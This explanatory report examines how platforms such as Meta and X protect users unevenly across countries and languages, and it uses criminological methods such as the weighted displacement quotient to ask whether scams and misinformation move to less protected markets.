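# Uneven AI safety enforcement across countries, and whether misuse moves to less protected ones

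## Safety enforcement by country and what it means for misuse to move

Safety enforcement means upholding a company's rules against misuse by detecting and reviewing violations, removing content, refusing requests and banning accounts. Social media platforms and AI companies sell their services across most of the world, but the people, software and laws behind their enforcement vary by country and language. This raises two separate questions: whether smaller and non-Western markets get less protection, and whether enforcement elsewhere has pushed misuse into those markets, which criminologists call displacement. A country can have weak protection for years without any scammers moving there, so evidence of unequal protection is not enough to show displacement.

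An experiment from November 2025 shows how much protection against the same advertisement can differ between countries. Horwitz (2025), a reporter for the news agency Reuters, wrote Facebook and Instagram ads that promised a return of 10 percent a week. Meta, which owns both platforms, prohibits such promises. Horwitz bought the ads through resellers after telling them that the ads broke the rules. Meta's system would not let Horwitz aim the ads at Taiwan or Singapore, which require advertisers to pass an identity check (advertiser verification) before their ads can run. The same ads ran in the US, Europe, India and Brazil, where they reached more than 20,000 users and prompted dozens of inquiries. Meta's software also offered ten alternative versions, some with AI-generated people and one with a line about living "paycheck to paycheck". Horwitz ran none of them, partly because Reuters forbids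 its reporters to make false statements, a rule that would not stop a fraudster.

The experiment is relevant to unequal protection, but it does not show misuse moving between countries, because nobody had run these ads in Taiwan and then moved them. Horwitz picked India and Brazil because Meta's tools suggested that engagement would be cheaper there, and low prices would attract a scammer even if every country enforced its rules equally well.

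### The layers between a scammer and a user

Several safeguards can protect people from a scam like this, and they do not all vary by country in the same way. If the scammer asks an AI model for the text and pictures, the model may refuse. Its developer trains those refusals into the model itself, so users in Lima and Oslo usually face the same ones, and differences are more likely to come from the language of the request. A developer can also create national differences deliberately by geoblocking, which means switching off a feature for users who appear to be in a particular country. The scammer can avoid the developer entirely by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

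Account monitoring comes next, at the AI company and again at the platform that carries the ad. Reuters (2025), drawing on internal Meta documents, reported that most advertisers need only a user account, which anyone can open with an email address or phone number and any name and birthdate. If Meta bans them, they can sign up again. Identity checks close much of that gap, but a platform can require them in one country and skip them in another. Meta's staff estimated that the company could introduce universal verification in less than six weeks in any country where it operates.

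Then a classifier, software that estimates how likely content is to break a rule, scores the ad and the advertiser. Horwitz and Tham reported that Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems are at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charges likely scammers below that threshold higher ad rates. Companies usually train classifiers separately for each language, and a language with few labelled examples tends to get a worse one. If a classifier scored a scam at 97 percent in English but only 80 percent in Khmer, because it had seen little Khmer, a single worldwide threshold of 95 percent would remove the English advertiser and only raise the Khmer advertiser's prices. Khmer speakers would then get less protection without anyone at the company having decided that they should.

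Human reviewers handle cases that software cannot settle, and they need to read the language and know the local references. More human review does not always mean more protection, though. A person must review flagged ads from Meta's official Chinese agency partners before they come down, while the system often shuts down other advertisers' flagged ads immediately, as Horwitz confirmed in an early test. Enforcement can therefore depend on where the advertiser buys the ad as well as on where the viewer lives.

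National laws differ by country and work mostly through the other layers of enforcement. A fine for running unverified ads gives a platform a reason to check accounts, and a duty to respond to reports gives it a reason to hire reviewers.

### Why companies protect some countries more than others

Enforcement is uneven partly because a classifier and a review team for a new language cost roughly the same to set up whether the language has a million users or a hundred million. A hypothetical cost of $2 million a year works out to two cents per user for 100 million users and $2 per user for one million. If advertising earns $40 a year per user in the large market and $3 in the small one, protection takes 0.05% of revenue in the large market and about 67% in the small one. A company that weighed only cost against revenue would give the small language very little protection.

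Taiwan and Singapore do not fit that account, since both are small and both had the protection that the US lacked in Horwitz's experiment. Legal pressure explains them better. According to Reuters, Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and thought that the company could lose up to 4.8 percent of its revenue by blocking unverified advertisers. That would be nearly $8 billion a year, based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta adopted a stance its staff called "reactive only", accepting universal verification only where lawmakers mandate it. Its lobbyists also tried to influence the mandates. In July 2025 one of them wrote that Hong Kong had relaxed planned rules on verifying financial advertisers after negotiations that produced a voluntary charter. Hong Kong regulators said, however, that those involved with the charter had no authority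 to impose verification. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, disputed that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and called verification "not a silver bullet".

Political risk can lead companies to protect users in a country without any new law. After Russian advertisers posed as American activists before the 2016 US election, Meta began in 2018 to require an identity document and a confirmed US address from anyone placing political ads. The manager who ran that programme expected the company to extend the checks to all advertisers, but it did not. In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about scam ads that included fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, and Meta feared that Japan would make advertiser verification compulsory. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find such ads in Meta's public Ad Library, ran the same searches repeatedly,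 and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. By the end they were finding fewer than 100 ads a week, and Japan did not impose the rule.

Stone replied that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform, so Japanese users gained real protection. Both descriptions can be true, and either way the effort followed the regulators' attention. Stone also said that Meta had set targets to cut scams in the countries where they were worst, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 percent in a year. That would be evidence against the idea that enforcement simply follows money and pressure, but a worldwide total can halve while some countries get worse.

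### Why offenders might move, and why they often do not

Police dealt with displacement long before online platforms did. If officers concentrate on one street corner, drug dealers may move to the next. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) lists five things an offender can change when one opportunity closes: the place, time, target, method or type of crime. Moving to another country is a change of place, but the other changes also matter when measuring that movement. A scammer whose ads no longer run in a country may keep operating there through private messages, so a count of ads alone would make enforcement look more successful than it was.

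Theories of crime differ on whether offenders move when an opportunity is blocked. If crime comes from fixed dispositions or poverty, blocking one opportunity leaves the motive intact, and the offender looks for another. In rational choice theory, offenders weigh effort, risk and reward, so some give up because moving takes effort and the next-best target is less attractive. The criminologist John Eck added that offenders are least likely to switch to unfamiliar places, times and targets, an idea known as familiarity decay. When police cracked down on prostitution and drug dealing in Jersey City, researchers interviewed the people involved and found that they tended to resist setting up elsewhere.

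Enforcement can also reduce crime in places it did not target. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement. It could happen through deterrence, if offenders do not know where the extra policing ends and so overestimate their risk in the next neighbourhood, or through discouragement, if they conclude that the whole area has become too much trouble.

Familiarity decay may apply less to online misuse, because it depends on effort and an advertiser can switch countries by ticking a different box. Some effort remains, since a scam still needs the victim's language, a plausible local celebrity and a way to collect the money, although AI tools have made it easier to translate the ad and fake the celebrity. In one respect, displacement is easier online than on the street, because it can happen without a new decision by the offender. If an advertiser has selected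 several countries and one blocks the ad, the platform's software can spend the budget on the rest, as Meta's own staff found with ads blocked in Taiwan.

But online enforcement is also unusually good at spreading protection to other countries. A platform that bans a scammer's whole account for an ad seen in Germany also stops that account's ads in Ghana. Geoblocks and national identity checks protect people inside the border but leave the offender free to continue outside it. How far protection spreads therefore depends largely on whether a safeguard applies to the offender or to the viewer's country.

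### What reviews of place-based policing found

The large body of evidence on policing mostly goes against the common assumption that crime just moves nearby. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, gathered 44 evaluations of policing aimed at particular places. The original evaluators reported displacement in 39 percent of them and none in 55 percent. Diffusion, where crime also falls in nearby areas, appeared in 43 percent. The percentages overlap because crime can rise on one side of a target area and fall on the other. The 43 percent is probably too low, because 52 percent of the studies gave no answer on diffusion, mainly because the evaluators had not examined it.

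Only 16 of the 44 evaluations had data good enough for a pooled estimate. Bowers and colleagues computed odds ratios, where a value above one means that crime fell relative to a control area. The ratio for the policed areas was 1.39 using the most favourable result from each study and 1.15 using the least favourable. For the surrounding areas it was 1.14 and 1.04, and the 1.04 was not statistically distinguishable from no change. On average, then, crime in the surrounding areas did not rise relative to the control areas, and it may have fallen slightly.

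*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 studies containing 78 tests of policing at "hot spots", the small places where crime concentrates. Of the 40 tests that measured effects on nearby areas, 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. The average effect was 0.086 standard deviations towards diffusion, which is small but statistically significant. Only one test, of foot patrols in Philadelphia, showed statistically significant displacement, and those patrols still prevented more violence than they displaced.

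In the awkward case of Bogotá, researchers randomly assigned 1,919 street segments to extra policing or city services, or to a control group, and reported that intensive patrols displaced more property crime than they prevented. Braga and colleagues questioned the design because many segments were next to each other and the treatment probably affected the controls.

Results are similar for larger areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a 2014 systematic review, covered 43 quasi-experiments in areas bigger than hot spots and pooled 20 of them. Crime fell significantly where the programmes ran, with no significant overall displacement of crime or diffusion of benefits.

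These results are a good reason not to assume that displacement happens, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't happen between countries. Most of the studies covered a block or two beyond the target, and 51 of the 65 in Braga and colleagues' review took place in the US. The criminologists Robert Barr and Ken Pease warned in 1990 that some displaced crime will always fall outside the places and offence types that a study examines. For example, none of these studies would have detected a crackdown in one country sending scams to another continent.

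### The weighted displacement quotient

The standard tool for putting a number on displacement is the weighted displacement quotient, which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson published in 2003. It needs counts from before (0) and after (1) an intervention in three areas: the target A, a nearby area B where offenders would probably go, and a control area C that the intervention should not touch. Ratcliffe and Breen give the formula as:

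WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The numerator is the change in B and the denominator is the change in A, both relative to the control. Cahill's *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (2011) and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* use the same expression with different letters.

In an invented example, a country tightens its checks and scam ads there fall from 1,000 to 400 a month. In a second country they rise from 500 to 650, and in the control they stay at 2,000. Each country's count is divided by the control's. The numerator is the change in the second country, 0.325 − 0.25 = 0.075, and the denominator is the change in the first, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The quotient is −0.25, so a quarter of the fall has reappeared in the second country, which gained 150 ads while the first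 lost 600.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the quotient by C1 makes it easier to see why this works. If r is C1/C0, the growth in the control, the quotient becomes (B1 − rB0) / (A1 − rA0). Each bracket is the actual count minus the count expected if the area had followed the control. Adding the two brackets and reversing the sign gives the total net effect, the number of cases prevented across both areas, which is 600 − 150 = 450 in the example.

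A quotient between 0 and −1 means that some misuse moved but the intervention still did more good than harm. At −1 the gain has vanished, and below −1 it would have been better to do nothing. Positive values indicate diffusion, and a value above 1 means that the neighbour gained more than the target did. All of this assumes that misuse in A really fell relative to the control, and the quotient is easy to fool when an assumption fails:

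| Invented case | A | B | C | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the fall reappears in B | 1,000 → 400 | 500 → 650 | 2,000 → 2,000 | −0.25 |
| Scams were growing by 30% anyway | 1,000 → 400 | 500 → 650 | 2,000 → 2,600 | 0 |
| The 150 ads move to the control instead | 1,000 → 400 | 500 → 500 | 2,000 → 2,150 | +0.06 |
| The intervention fails | 1,000 → 1,100 | 500 → 550 | 2,000 → 2,000 | +0.5 |

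If scams are growing everywhere, the second country's rise from 500 to 650 is exactly what one would expect without displacement. If the displaced ads land in the control country, real displacement looks like a slight diffusion of benefits. And if the intervention fails and misuse grows in both places, the quotient of two positive numbers looks like a sizable diffusion of benefits, which is why Ratcliffe and Breen also report the numerator and denominator separately.

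The quotient is also only descriptive. Cahill recommends it to practitioners as a sign that displacement may be present, not as a measure of its absolute size. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that the quotient cannot have confidence intervals but that a related statistic, the weighted displacement difference, can. Without an interval, readers cannot tell a quotient of −0.25 from noise, especially when A has barely changed, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

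### What a test across countries would need

Testing for displacement between countries requires a change in enforcement that happened in one country on a known date, such as a law taking effect or a platform switching off a feature. It also requires counts of the same misuse in other countries before and after that date, and a control. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing asks that comparison areas be logically related to the target, proportionate to it and free of contamination, meaning that the intervention must not affect the control. Each condition is harder to meet online. The "nearby" countries are those the same offenders can reach next, because they share a language or are covered by the same advertising campaigns, so geography is a poor guide to them. Clean controls are scarce because an advertiser can reach almost any country through the same platform. Displaced misuse can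 also be spread too thinly to detect. If 150 displaced ads scatter evenly over 50 countries, each receives three, too few for a monthly count to pick up.

Platforms' figures are also a problem because they count only the misuse the platforms detected. Scams can move to a country with few reviewers without showing up in the figures. If the platform then hires reviewers there, the figures jump, even though misuse may not have changed. In Japan, Meta staff searched for the same terms as the regulators and deleted what they found. If scammers were also using other words, those searches would have shown a steeper fall in scams than users saw. Police reports and victim surveys avoid some of these problems, but they are slow and incomplete.

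On its own, rising misuse in a weakly protected country is therefore poor evidence of displacement. Ratcliffe and Breen quote the criminologist Ronald Clarke's warning that people have sometimes blamed displacement for increases that "might have occurred anyway". Misuse may have risen because more people came online, advertising became cheaper, or AI tools started to write convincing text in the local language. To suggest displacement, the rise has to match the timing of a change elsewhere and exceed the rise in the control.

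Stronger evidence that misuse has moved comes from tracking the same advertiser, account or image across countries. If it disappears from one country and then turns up more often in another, growth in the number of internet users cannot explain the change. Outsiders can rarely see this, and the platforms that can seldom publish it. Most public evidence compares countries at a single moment, for instance by counting moderators or testing how often a model refuses. Such comparisons can show that protection is unequal, but not that misuse has moved, however large the gap.

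## Facebook's ranking of countries and its misinformation budget

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave US regulators and Congress a large set of the company's internal documents, and a group of news organisations obtained redacted copies. The documents describe a ranking of countries by how much protection they would get around elections. Managers presented it to Facebook's safety staff at the end of 2019, according to Platformer's *The tier list*, an account by one of the outlets that read the documents:

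| Tier | Countries | Protection around elections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, US | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously, dashboards for analysing activity, and warnings to local election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, minus some resources for enforcing the rules and for warnings outside the period directly around the election |
| Two | 22 countries | No war rooms |
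| Three | The rest of the world | Review of election material only if moderators escalated it |

Only 30 countries ranked above tier three, so most of the world was in tier three, probably including some small rich countries. The tiers governed extra work on elections, and ordinary content moderation presumably continued in tier three wherever Facebook had people and software for the language. But the election staff acted there only on posts that moderators sent them, and moderators could not escalate posts in languages they did not read. A country with few moderators in its languages would therefore have appeared to have few problems.

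### Top priority without Hindi or Bengali classifiers

Brazil and India ranked above Germany and Italy, so the list did not simply favour Western countries. But a place in the top tier did not guarantee good protection. An internal case study of India examined groups and pages that spread anti-Muslim material for the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation close to the governing party. One RSS user had generated more than 30 million views. The staff wrote that Facebook had no Hindi or Bengali classifiers, so "much of this content is never flagged or actioned". War rooms can deal with posts that someone has found, but at India's scale software has to find most of them.

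Politics also limited enforcement. The same staff had not nominated the RSS for designation under Facebook's rules, citing "political sensitivities." An Associated Press report on the leaked documents, carried by Michigan Public (2021), found that Facebook had been selective in curbing hate speech, particularly anti-Muslim content, in India, its largest growth market. Fear of offending people close to the government seems to have discouraged Facebook from removing content there, whereas fear of regulators later led Meta, as the company is now called, to delete scam ads in Japan.

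The case study has no date, and Facebook may have closed the Hindi and Bengali gap soon afterwards. In October 2021 it listed seven languages in which it ran proactive hate-speech detection: Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Amharic, Oromo and Burmese. But Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, although its own staff had put all three in the highest risk group in 2020. Ethiopia also lacked hate-speech classifiers, according to Platformer. By December 2020 Facebook had placed language experts in six of ten "tier one" countries and in no tier-two country. The 2019 list had only five countries in tier one, so those ten must come from a later version or a separate ranking.

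An internal Facebook note estimated that building hate-speech classifiers and improving enforcement would take about a year after a country became a priority. The note proposed building classifiers for countries with continuing violence and using "rapid response tools" for temporary outbreaks. This is a sensible way to allocate engineers, but it requires predicting which violence will last. If Ethiopia had become a priority when war broke out in its Tigray region in November 2020, the classifier would, by that estimate, have been ready about halfway through the two-year war.

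One of the faster measures was to show suspect posts to fewer people while staff investigated them. Facebook did this in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia around elections and unrest, according to its own account, *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (Sissons and Isaac, 2021). The reduction depends on how likely a classifier rates a post to break the hate-speech rules, so a post rated at 25 percent may lose less reach than one rated at 50 percent. The measure can therefore do little in a language that has no classifier.

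Cost also mattered. In May 2019 the company decided to make hate speech harder to report and to close some reports automatically, including reports on posts few people had seen. The change had some justification, since reviewers found no violation in 75 percent of hate-speech reports, but the company was also exceeding its budget for human review. Closing reports on little-seen posts probably affects small languages the most, because few people can read posts in them.

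### What the 87 percent measures

The most quoted figure from the documents is a split of 87 percent for the US and 13 percent for everyone else, but accounts differ on what was being divided. The New York Times called it the company's "global budget for time spent on classifying misinformation", a description that New Straits Times (2021) repeated. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling or removing false and misleading information, with 13 percent of that time spent on content from outside the US. Haugen told the US Senate that 87 percent of misinformation spending went on English, which is a different claim because people in India and Nigeria also post in English. Other accounts describe the figure as 2020 spending on detection algorithms.

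The two newspapers' versions are consistent, because a time budget is measured in hours and the percentages match. The figure is best read as the share of working time that Facebook's staff and contractors spent finding and classifying misinformation in 2020. It excludes hate speech, scams and most other safety work. It also excludes engineers' spending on algorithms, though that version may have arisen because people's labels help train classifiers.

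At 2,000 hours a year per person, 3.2 million hours is the work of 1,600 people, about 1,400 of them on US content and 200 on content from other countries. The New York Times put North America at 10 percent of Facebook's daily users. On those numbers, the US got roughly 60 times as much of this work per user as other countries.

Andy Stone, the company's spokesperson, objected that the figures omitted outside fact-checking organisations, most of which work outside the US. This is a fair objection to the exact split, but the fact-checkers' hours cannot explain the gap. To match the US hours per user, fact-checkers in the rest of the world would have had to add more than 24 million hours, or about 12,000 people working full time, far more than such organisations employed. A better reason for caution is that 2020 was a US presidential election year, which would have shifted hours towards the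 US.

The Washington Post reported a similar split from another 2020 summary, with 84 percent for the US and 16 percent for a "Rest of World" that included India, France and Italy. This split separated the US from all other countries, including rich democracies. All of these figures are about unequal protection, not whether misuse moved to less protected countries.

### Ranking by severity, and what happened in Myanmar and Ethiopia

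Facebook defended spending more on some countries by saying they faced greater danger. Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company followed the UN's principles for business, which ask companies to weigh the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can remedy it. Sissons and Isaac wrote that the company reviewed countries every six months, using its own platform data and more than 60 outside sources on conflict and human rights. The review also considered how central Facebook's apps were to a society and current events there, such as elections or atrocities. Sissons added that even the UN has only six official languages, while Facebook had native speakers moderating posts in more than 70.

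Ranking countries by severity is reasonable, since Norway and Ethiopia should not get identical protection, but highly ranked countries did not reliably get the tools. Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia were in the highest risk group but lacked software that Facebook ran in the US. Facebook's October 2021 list of seven languages omits Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, although the company had by then hired people who could review posts in Tigrinya.

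From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar, and that its response had been slow and ineffective. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough. A federal court in California later dismissed a claim by Rohingya refugees without deciding whether the company had contributed to the violence. The expulsions and Facebook's poor response came before the 2019 tiers, so the ranking cannot have caused them. The failure in Myanmar is probably part of why Facebook started ranking countries by risk.

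The Ethiopian case is still open. Abrham Meareg says Facebook posts led attackers to his father, a university professor, whom they killed in November 2021. Meareg and others sued Meta in Kenya, and in April 2025 the High Court there ruled that it could hear the case. It did not rule on whether Meta was to blame.

Meta relies on local organisations, its Trusted Partners, to alert it to dangerous content in places it knows poorly. *Safety at Stake* (2023), a review of the programme by the media-support charity Internews, found that partners could wait months for an answer to reports about the Tigray war, compared with 72 hours for reports about the war in Ukraine. Even quick answers might not have prevented any killings, since armies and militias had other ways to organise.

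### The US loses fact-checking while other countries keep it

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the US. Elsewhere, independent organisations still rate posts for accuracy. According to Meta, if a fact-checker rates a post false or altered, the company labels it and any near-identical copies, shows them to far fewer people and rejects ads with the same content. Pages that keep sharing such posts lose reach and can lose the right to advertise.

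Since April 2025, US users have had Community Notes instead, which are short corrections that other users write. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes* (2026), a note does not reduce a post's reach, and contributors cannot attach one to an ad, so notes do not protect users from scam ads. The United States, which got 87 percent of the hours in 2020, now has a weaker version of this safeguard than Kenya or Poland.

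Meta says the US programme has more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and that it produces twice the daily volume of the old fact-checks. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the EU in 2025. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers and so has an interest in the question. The first figure counts notes and the second counts labelled content, and one note can appear on several posts. Still, much of the gap probably comes from copies, because Meta's software automatically applies a fact-checker's label to near-identical posts, while contributors have to agree before a note is added to a copy.

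Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tested coverage more directly. Of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, 3.0 percent carried a note. The rate on X, which has run its own Community Notes since 2021, was 20.5 percent. Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its programme is young and already labels twice as many posts a day as fact-checking did. Meta's claim and the low coverage rate can both be true if contributors choose different posts from the ones professional fact-checkers would choose.

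Cutting fact-checking in the US also affects readers abroad. Community Notes are visible only where Meta has launched the feature, and Mündges points out that Meta discourages fact-checkers elsewhere from labelling publishers outside their own country. A false post from a US publisher can therefore reach readers in Kenya with neither a fact-check label nor a note. A change to enforcement in one country can weaken protection in others, though this is not displacement, because no offender has moved.

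The US change might have been a good test of whether misuse moves to less protected countries. If it does, pages that fact-checkers had penalised in other countries should have turned towards American audiences. Outsiders cannot easily check this, partly because there seems to be no public count of fact-checked posts in the US before the change, or at least none that Mündges knew of.

Fact-checking continues outside the US in late 2026, but Meta reduced its funding when it renewed fact-checkers' contracts for the year, according to press reports cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Meta funds the Board to review its moderation decisions. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, aiming to replace fact-checking there. It gave no date for the switch, and no notes are public during the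 test. Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, as Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* noted. A day later, the Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

In March the Board had advised Meta to keep notes out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also advised leaving repressive countries out of the first expansion until Meta could prove that it would protect contributors' identities. The test includes Nicaragua and Venezuela. Freedom House, whose ratings the Board suggested using, classes both as not free. Meta has not broken the advice yet, because the test does not make notes public and so does not count as a launch.

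The Board also asked to see Meta's criteria for choosing countries every six months. In its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta agreed to do this in part and said it would build on the processes it already uses to rank countries. One of them, the Integrity Country Prioritization Index, ranks countries twice a year by their risk of offline harm and violence, so it appears to continue the review that Facebook defended in 2021.

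### Community Notes in languages with few raters

Meta's notes work in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. These languages suit most people in the 16 test countries, but they leave out Guaraní, which most Paraguayans speak. The Board advised Meta to delay notes in countries whose languages it cannot support.

The best evidence on smaller languages comes from X, which publishes its ratings and whose open-source algorithm Meta adapted. The algorithm tries to explain every rating with a formula:

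rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, and i_n is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. The last term is large when the rater and the note lean the same way. If only one political camp likes a note, the formula attributes the good ratings to shared viewpoint and i_n stays low. X publishes notes with a high i_n, so a note needs good ratings from more than one camp, which it may never get in a language with few speakers.

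Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted this model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes on X. Only 1,921 of the notes were in Greek. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, against 37 overall, and X published a smaller share of Greek notes. To separate the effect of having few ratings from everything else, they calculated what the share would be if each language's notes attracted as many ratings as notes do overall:

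| Notes in | Published | Published, adjusted for number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All languages | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Greek | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| Hindi | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Arabic | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Korean | 14.2% | 22.8% |

The adjustment closes the Greek gap, so the shortage of raters explains most of it. The numerous notes in Portuguese, French and Turkish did better than average even without the adjustment, so English has no general advantage. The exception is Hindi, which stays below average after the adjustment, and Andreou and Sirivianos could not tell why. Hindi had only 2,540 notes, barely more than Greek, although it has many times as many speakers. Some Indian users may write their notes in English.

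These figures probably overstate how well small languages do, because Andreou and Sirivianos dropped notes with fewer than five ratings, which are likely to be more common where raters are scarce. Publication also brings a note more readers and ratings. Since the number of ratings is partly a result of publication, adjusting for it may correct too much.

The system can work in a small language when enough people rate notes. X published 31 percent of Greek notes with between 100 and 499 ratings, compared with 18 percent of all notes in that range. The Board thought notes might be useful in languages where professional fact-checking is limited or absent. But notes often cite fact-checkers, so they may be least useful in the places that lack them. They are also slow. In studies the Board cited, the average delay on X was 26 hours in one case and 65.7 hours in another, and by then most people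 who will see a viral post have already seen it.

Agreement between opposing camps can also be the wrong test for a note. X's model places everyone on a single scale, which Andreou and Sirivianos found roughly matches the left-right political divide. The Board warned that two majority groups might disagree about politics but share a prejudice against a minority, so the algorithm could approve a hostile note because both groups support it. Using this test in Myanmar in 2017 would have been dangerous because people on different political sides were hostile to the Rohingya.

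AI could supply more notes in small languages. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to figures that Mündges cites, but Meta told the Board that it does not plan to allow AI note writers. More notes would also do little to help in Greek, because Greek notes already have too few raters and the same people would have to rate the extra ones.

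## Moderators per language in the European Union and on Twitter

Platforms also spread their paid moderators unevenly across languages, and in the European Union the largest ones have to publish the numbers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million EU users. These platforms must report on their moderation teams at least every six months, including which languages the moderators know, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) recorded that seventeen platforms and two search engines had published a first report by November 2023. The reporting rules set no minimum number of moderators for any language.

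### Dividing moderators by posts

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a 2025 study by the Oxford researcher Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, compared the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language, because a moderator count means little without knowing how much they have to read. The counts came from reports that YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. The researchers averaged the counts over that period and recorded zero moderators for any EU language missing from a report.

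The researchers had to estimate the amount of content in each language themselves. For X, known as Twitter until 2023, they used all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. For YouTube, they used a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the language of each item, and the researchers corrected its scores using labels from native speakers.

The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reported that X had 27 moderators per million daily posts in English. The rate for Portuguese was 9 percent of that, and for Arabic and Spanish 7 percent each, or roughly two moderators per million posts. Each English-speaking moderator therefore had about 37,000 posts a day to cover, and each Spanish-speaking one more than 500,000.

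The gap between Italian and Bulgarian on X was larger still. A language's allocation is its moderators (M) divided by its posts (P), so the comparison is:

(M_Italian / P_Italian) ÷ (M_Bulgarian / P_Bulgarian) = (M_Italian / M_Bulgarian) ÷ (P_Italian / P_Bulgarian)

The two languages had similar numbers of moderators, so the first ratio on the right is about 1. Italian posts were 78 times as common as Bulgarian ones, so the second is 78. Dividing 1 by 78 gives 0.013, so an Italian post had about 1.3 percent as much moderator time available as a Bulgarian one. To make the time per post equal, X would have needed 78 Italian moderators for each Bulgarian one.

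This does not mean that Bulgarians were well protected. Bulgarian and German were the only languages on X with more moderators per post than English, but a company cannot hire less than one person, so any small language with one moderator looks well staffed. One person cannot cover nights and holidays, and if that person resigns, the language has no moderator.

X already had no moderators for many EU languages, which left about 16 million people, 14 percent of its EU users, without a moderator for their national language. The same was true of 8 million LinkedIn users (16 percent) and 7 million Snapchat users (7 percent), while YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some moderators for nearly every official EU language. Some of the 16 million X users still posted in languages that had moderators. In countries whose official language had no moderators on X, that language made up only 31 percent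 of tweets on average, so many people there were probably writing in English or another language that X did cover.

YouTube spread its moderators more evenly across languages than X did. Most EU languages had more moderators relative to their content than English did, though Spanish and Portuguese notably did not. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese averaged 55 percent of English's allocation on YouTube, compared with 7.5 percent on X.

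The YouTube figure is less certain than X's. The DSA concerns users in the EU, so a platform's moderator count may leave out people in Mexico City or Cairo who review Spanish or Arabic posts from outside the EU, while the researchers' count of content includes those posts. That would make the three languages look worse staffed than they are. This is less of a problem for X, which reports a single team that handles cases from across the world.

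Neither market size nor wealth explains X's staffing pattern well. Spanish and Portuguese have huge numbers of speakers, and Italy is a rich country with plenty of posts to advertise beside, yet German had the most moderators after English. Germany had its own law on illegal posts, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), years before the DSA. That fits the idea that platforms hire more moderators where regulators pay attention, although one country is weak evidence.

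### X's staff after the cuts

X's first report, in autumn 2023, listed 2,294 moderators, of whom fewer than 10 percent mainly spoke a language other than English, the Daily Dot reported. In the next report, the team was almost 20 percent smaller and covered fewer EU languages. The Commission then demanded internal documents about the cuts, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*. A later X report, apparently from 2025, covers April to September and lists 1,275 people.

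| Main language of X's moderators | Autumn 2023 | April–September, apparently 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| English | more than 2,060 | 1,117 |
| German | 81 | 69 |
| French | 52 | 67 |
| Spanish | 20 | 15 |
| Italian | 2 | 1 |
| All languages | 2,294 | 1,275 |

The gap between English and the other languages has narrowed a little, but only because X cut its number of English-speaking moderators almost in half. French was the only language in the table to gain moderators. Nearly every language had fewer than before, so the ratios alone give a misleading impression of progress towards equal protection.

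Five more people mainly spoke Portuguese and one Bulgarian, which brings the total for the seven languages to exactly 1,275. X either had no moderators whose main language was Arabic or counted them under English. Some staff also knew a second language, including 41 with Spanish and 22 with Portuguese. Half of the EU's 24 official languages, including Dutch, Romanian, Swedish and Czech, appear on neither list. Polish appears once, as one person's second language.

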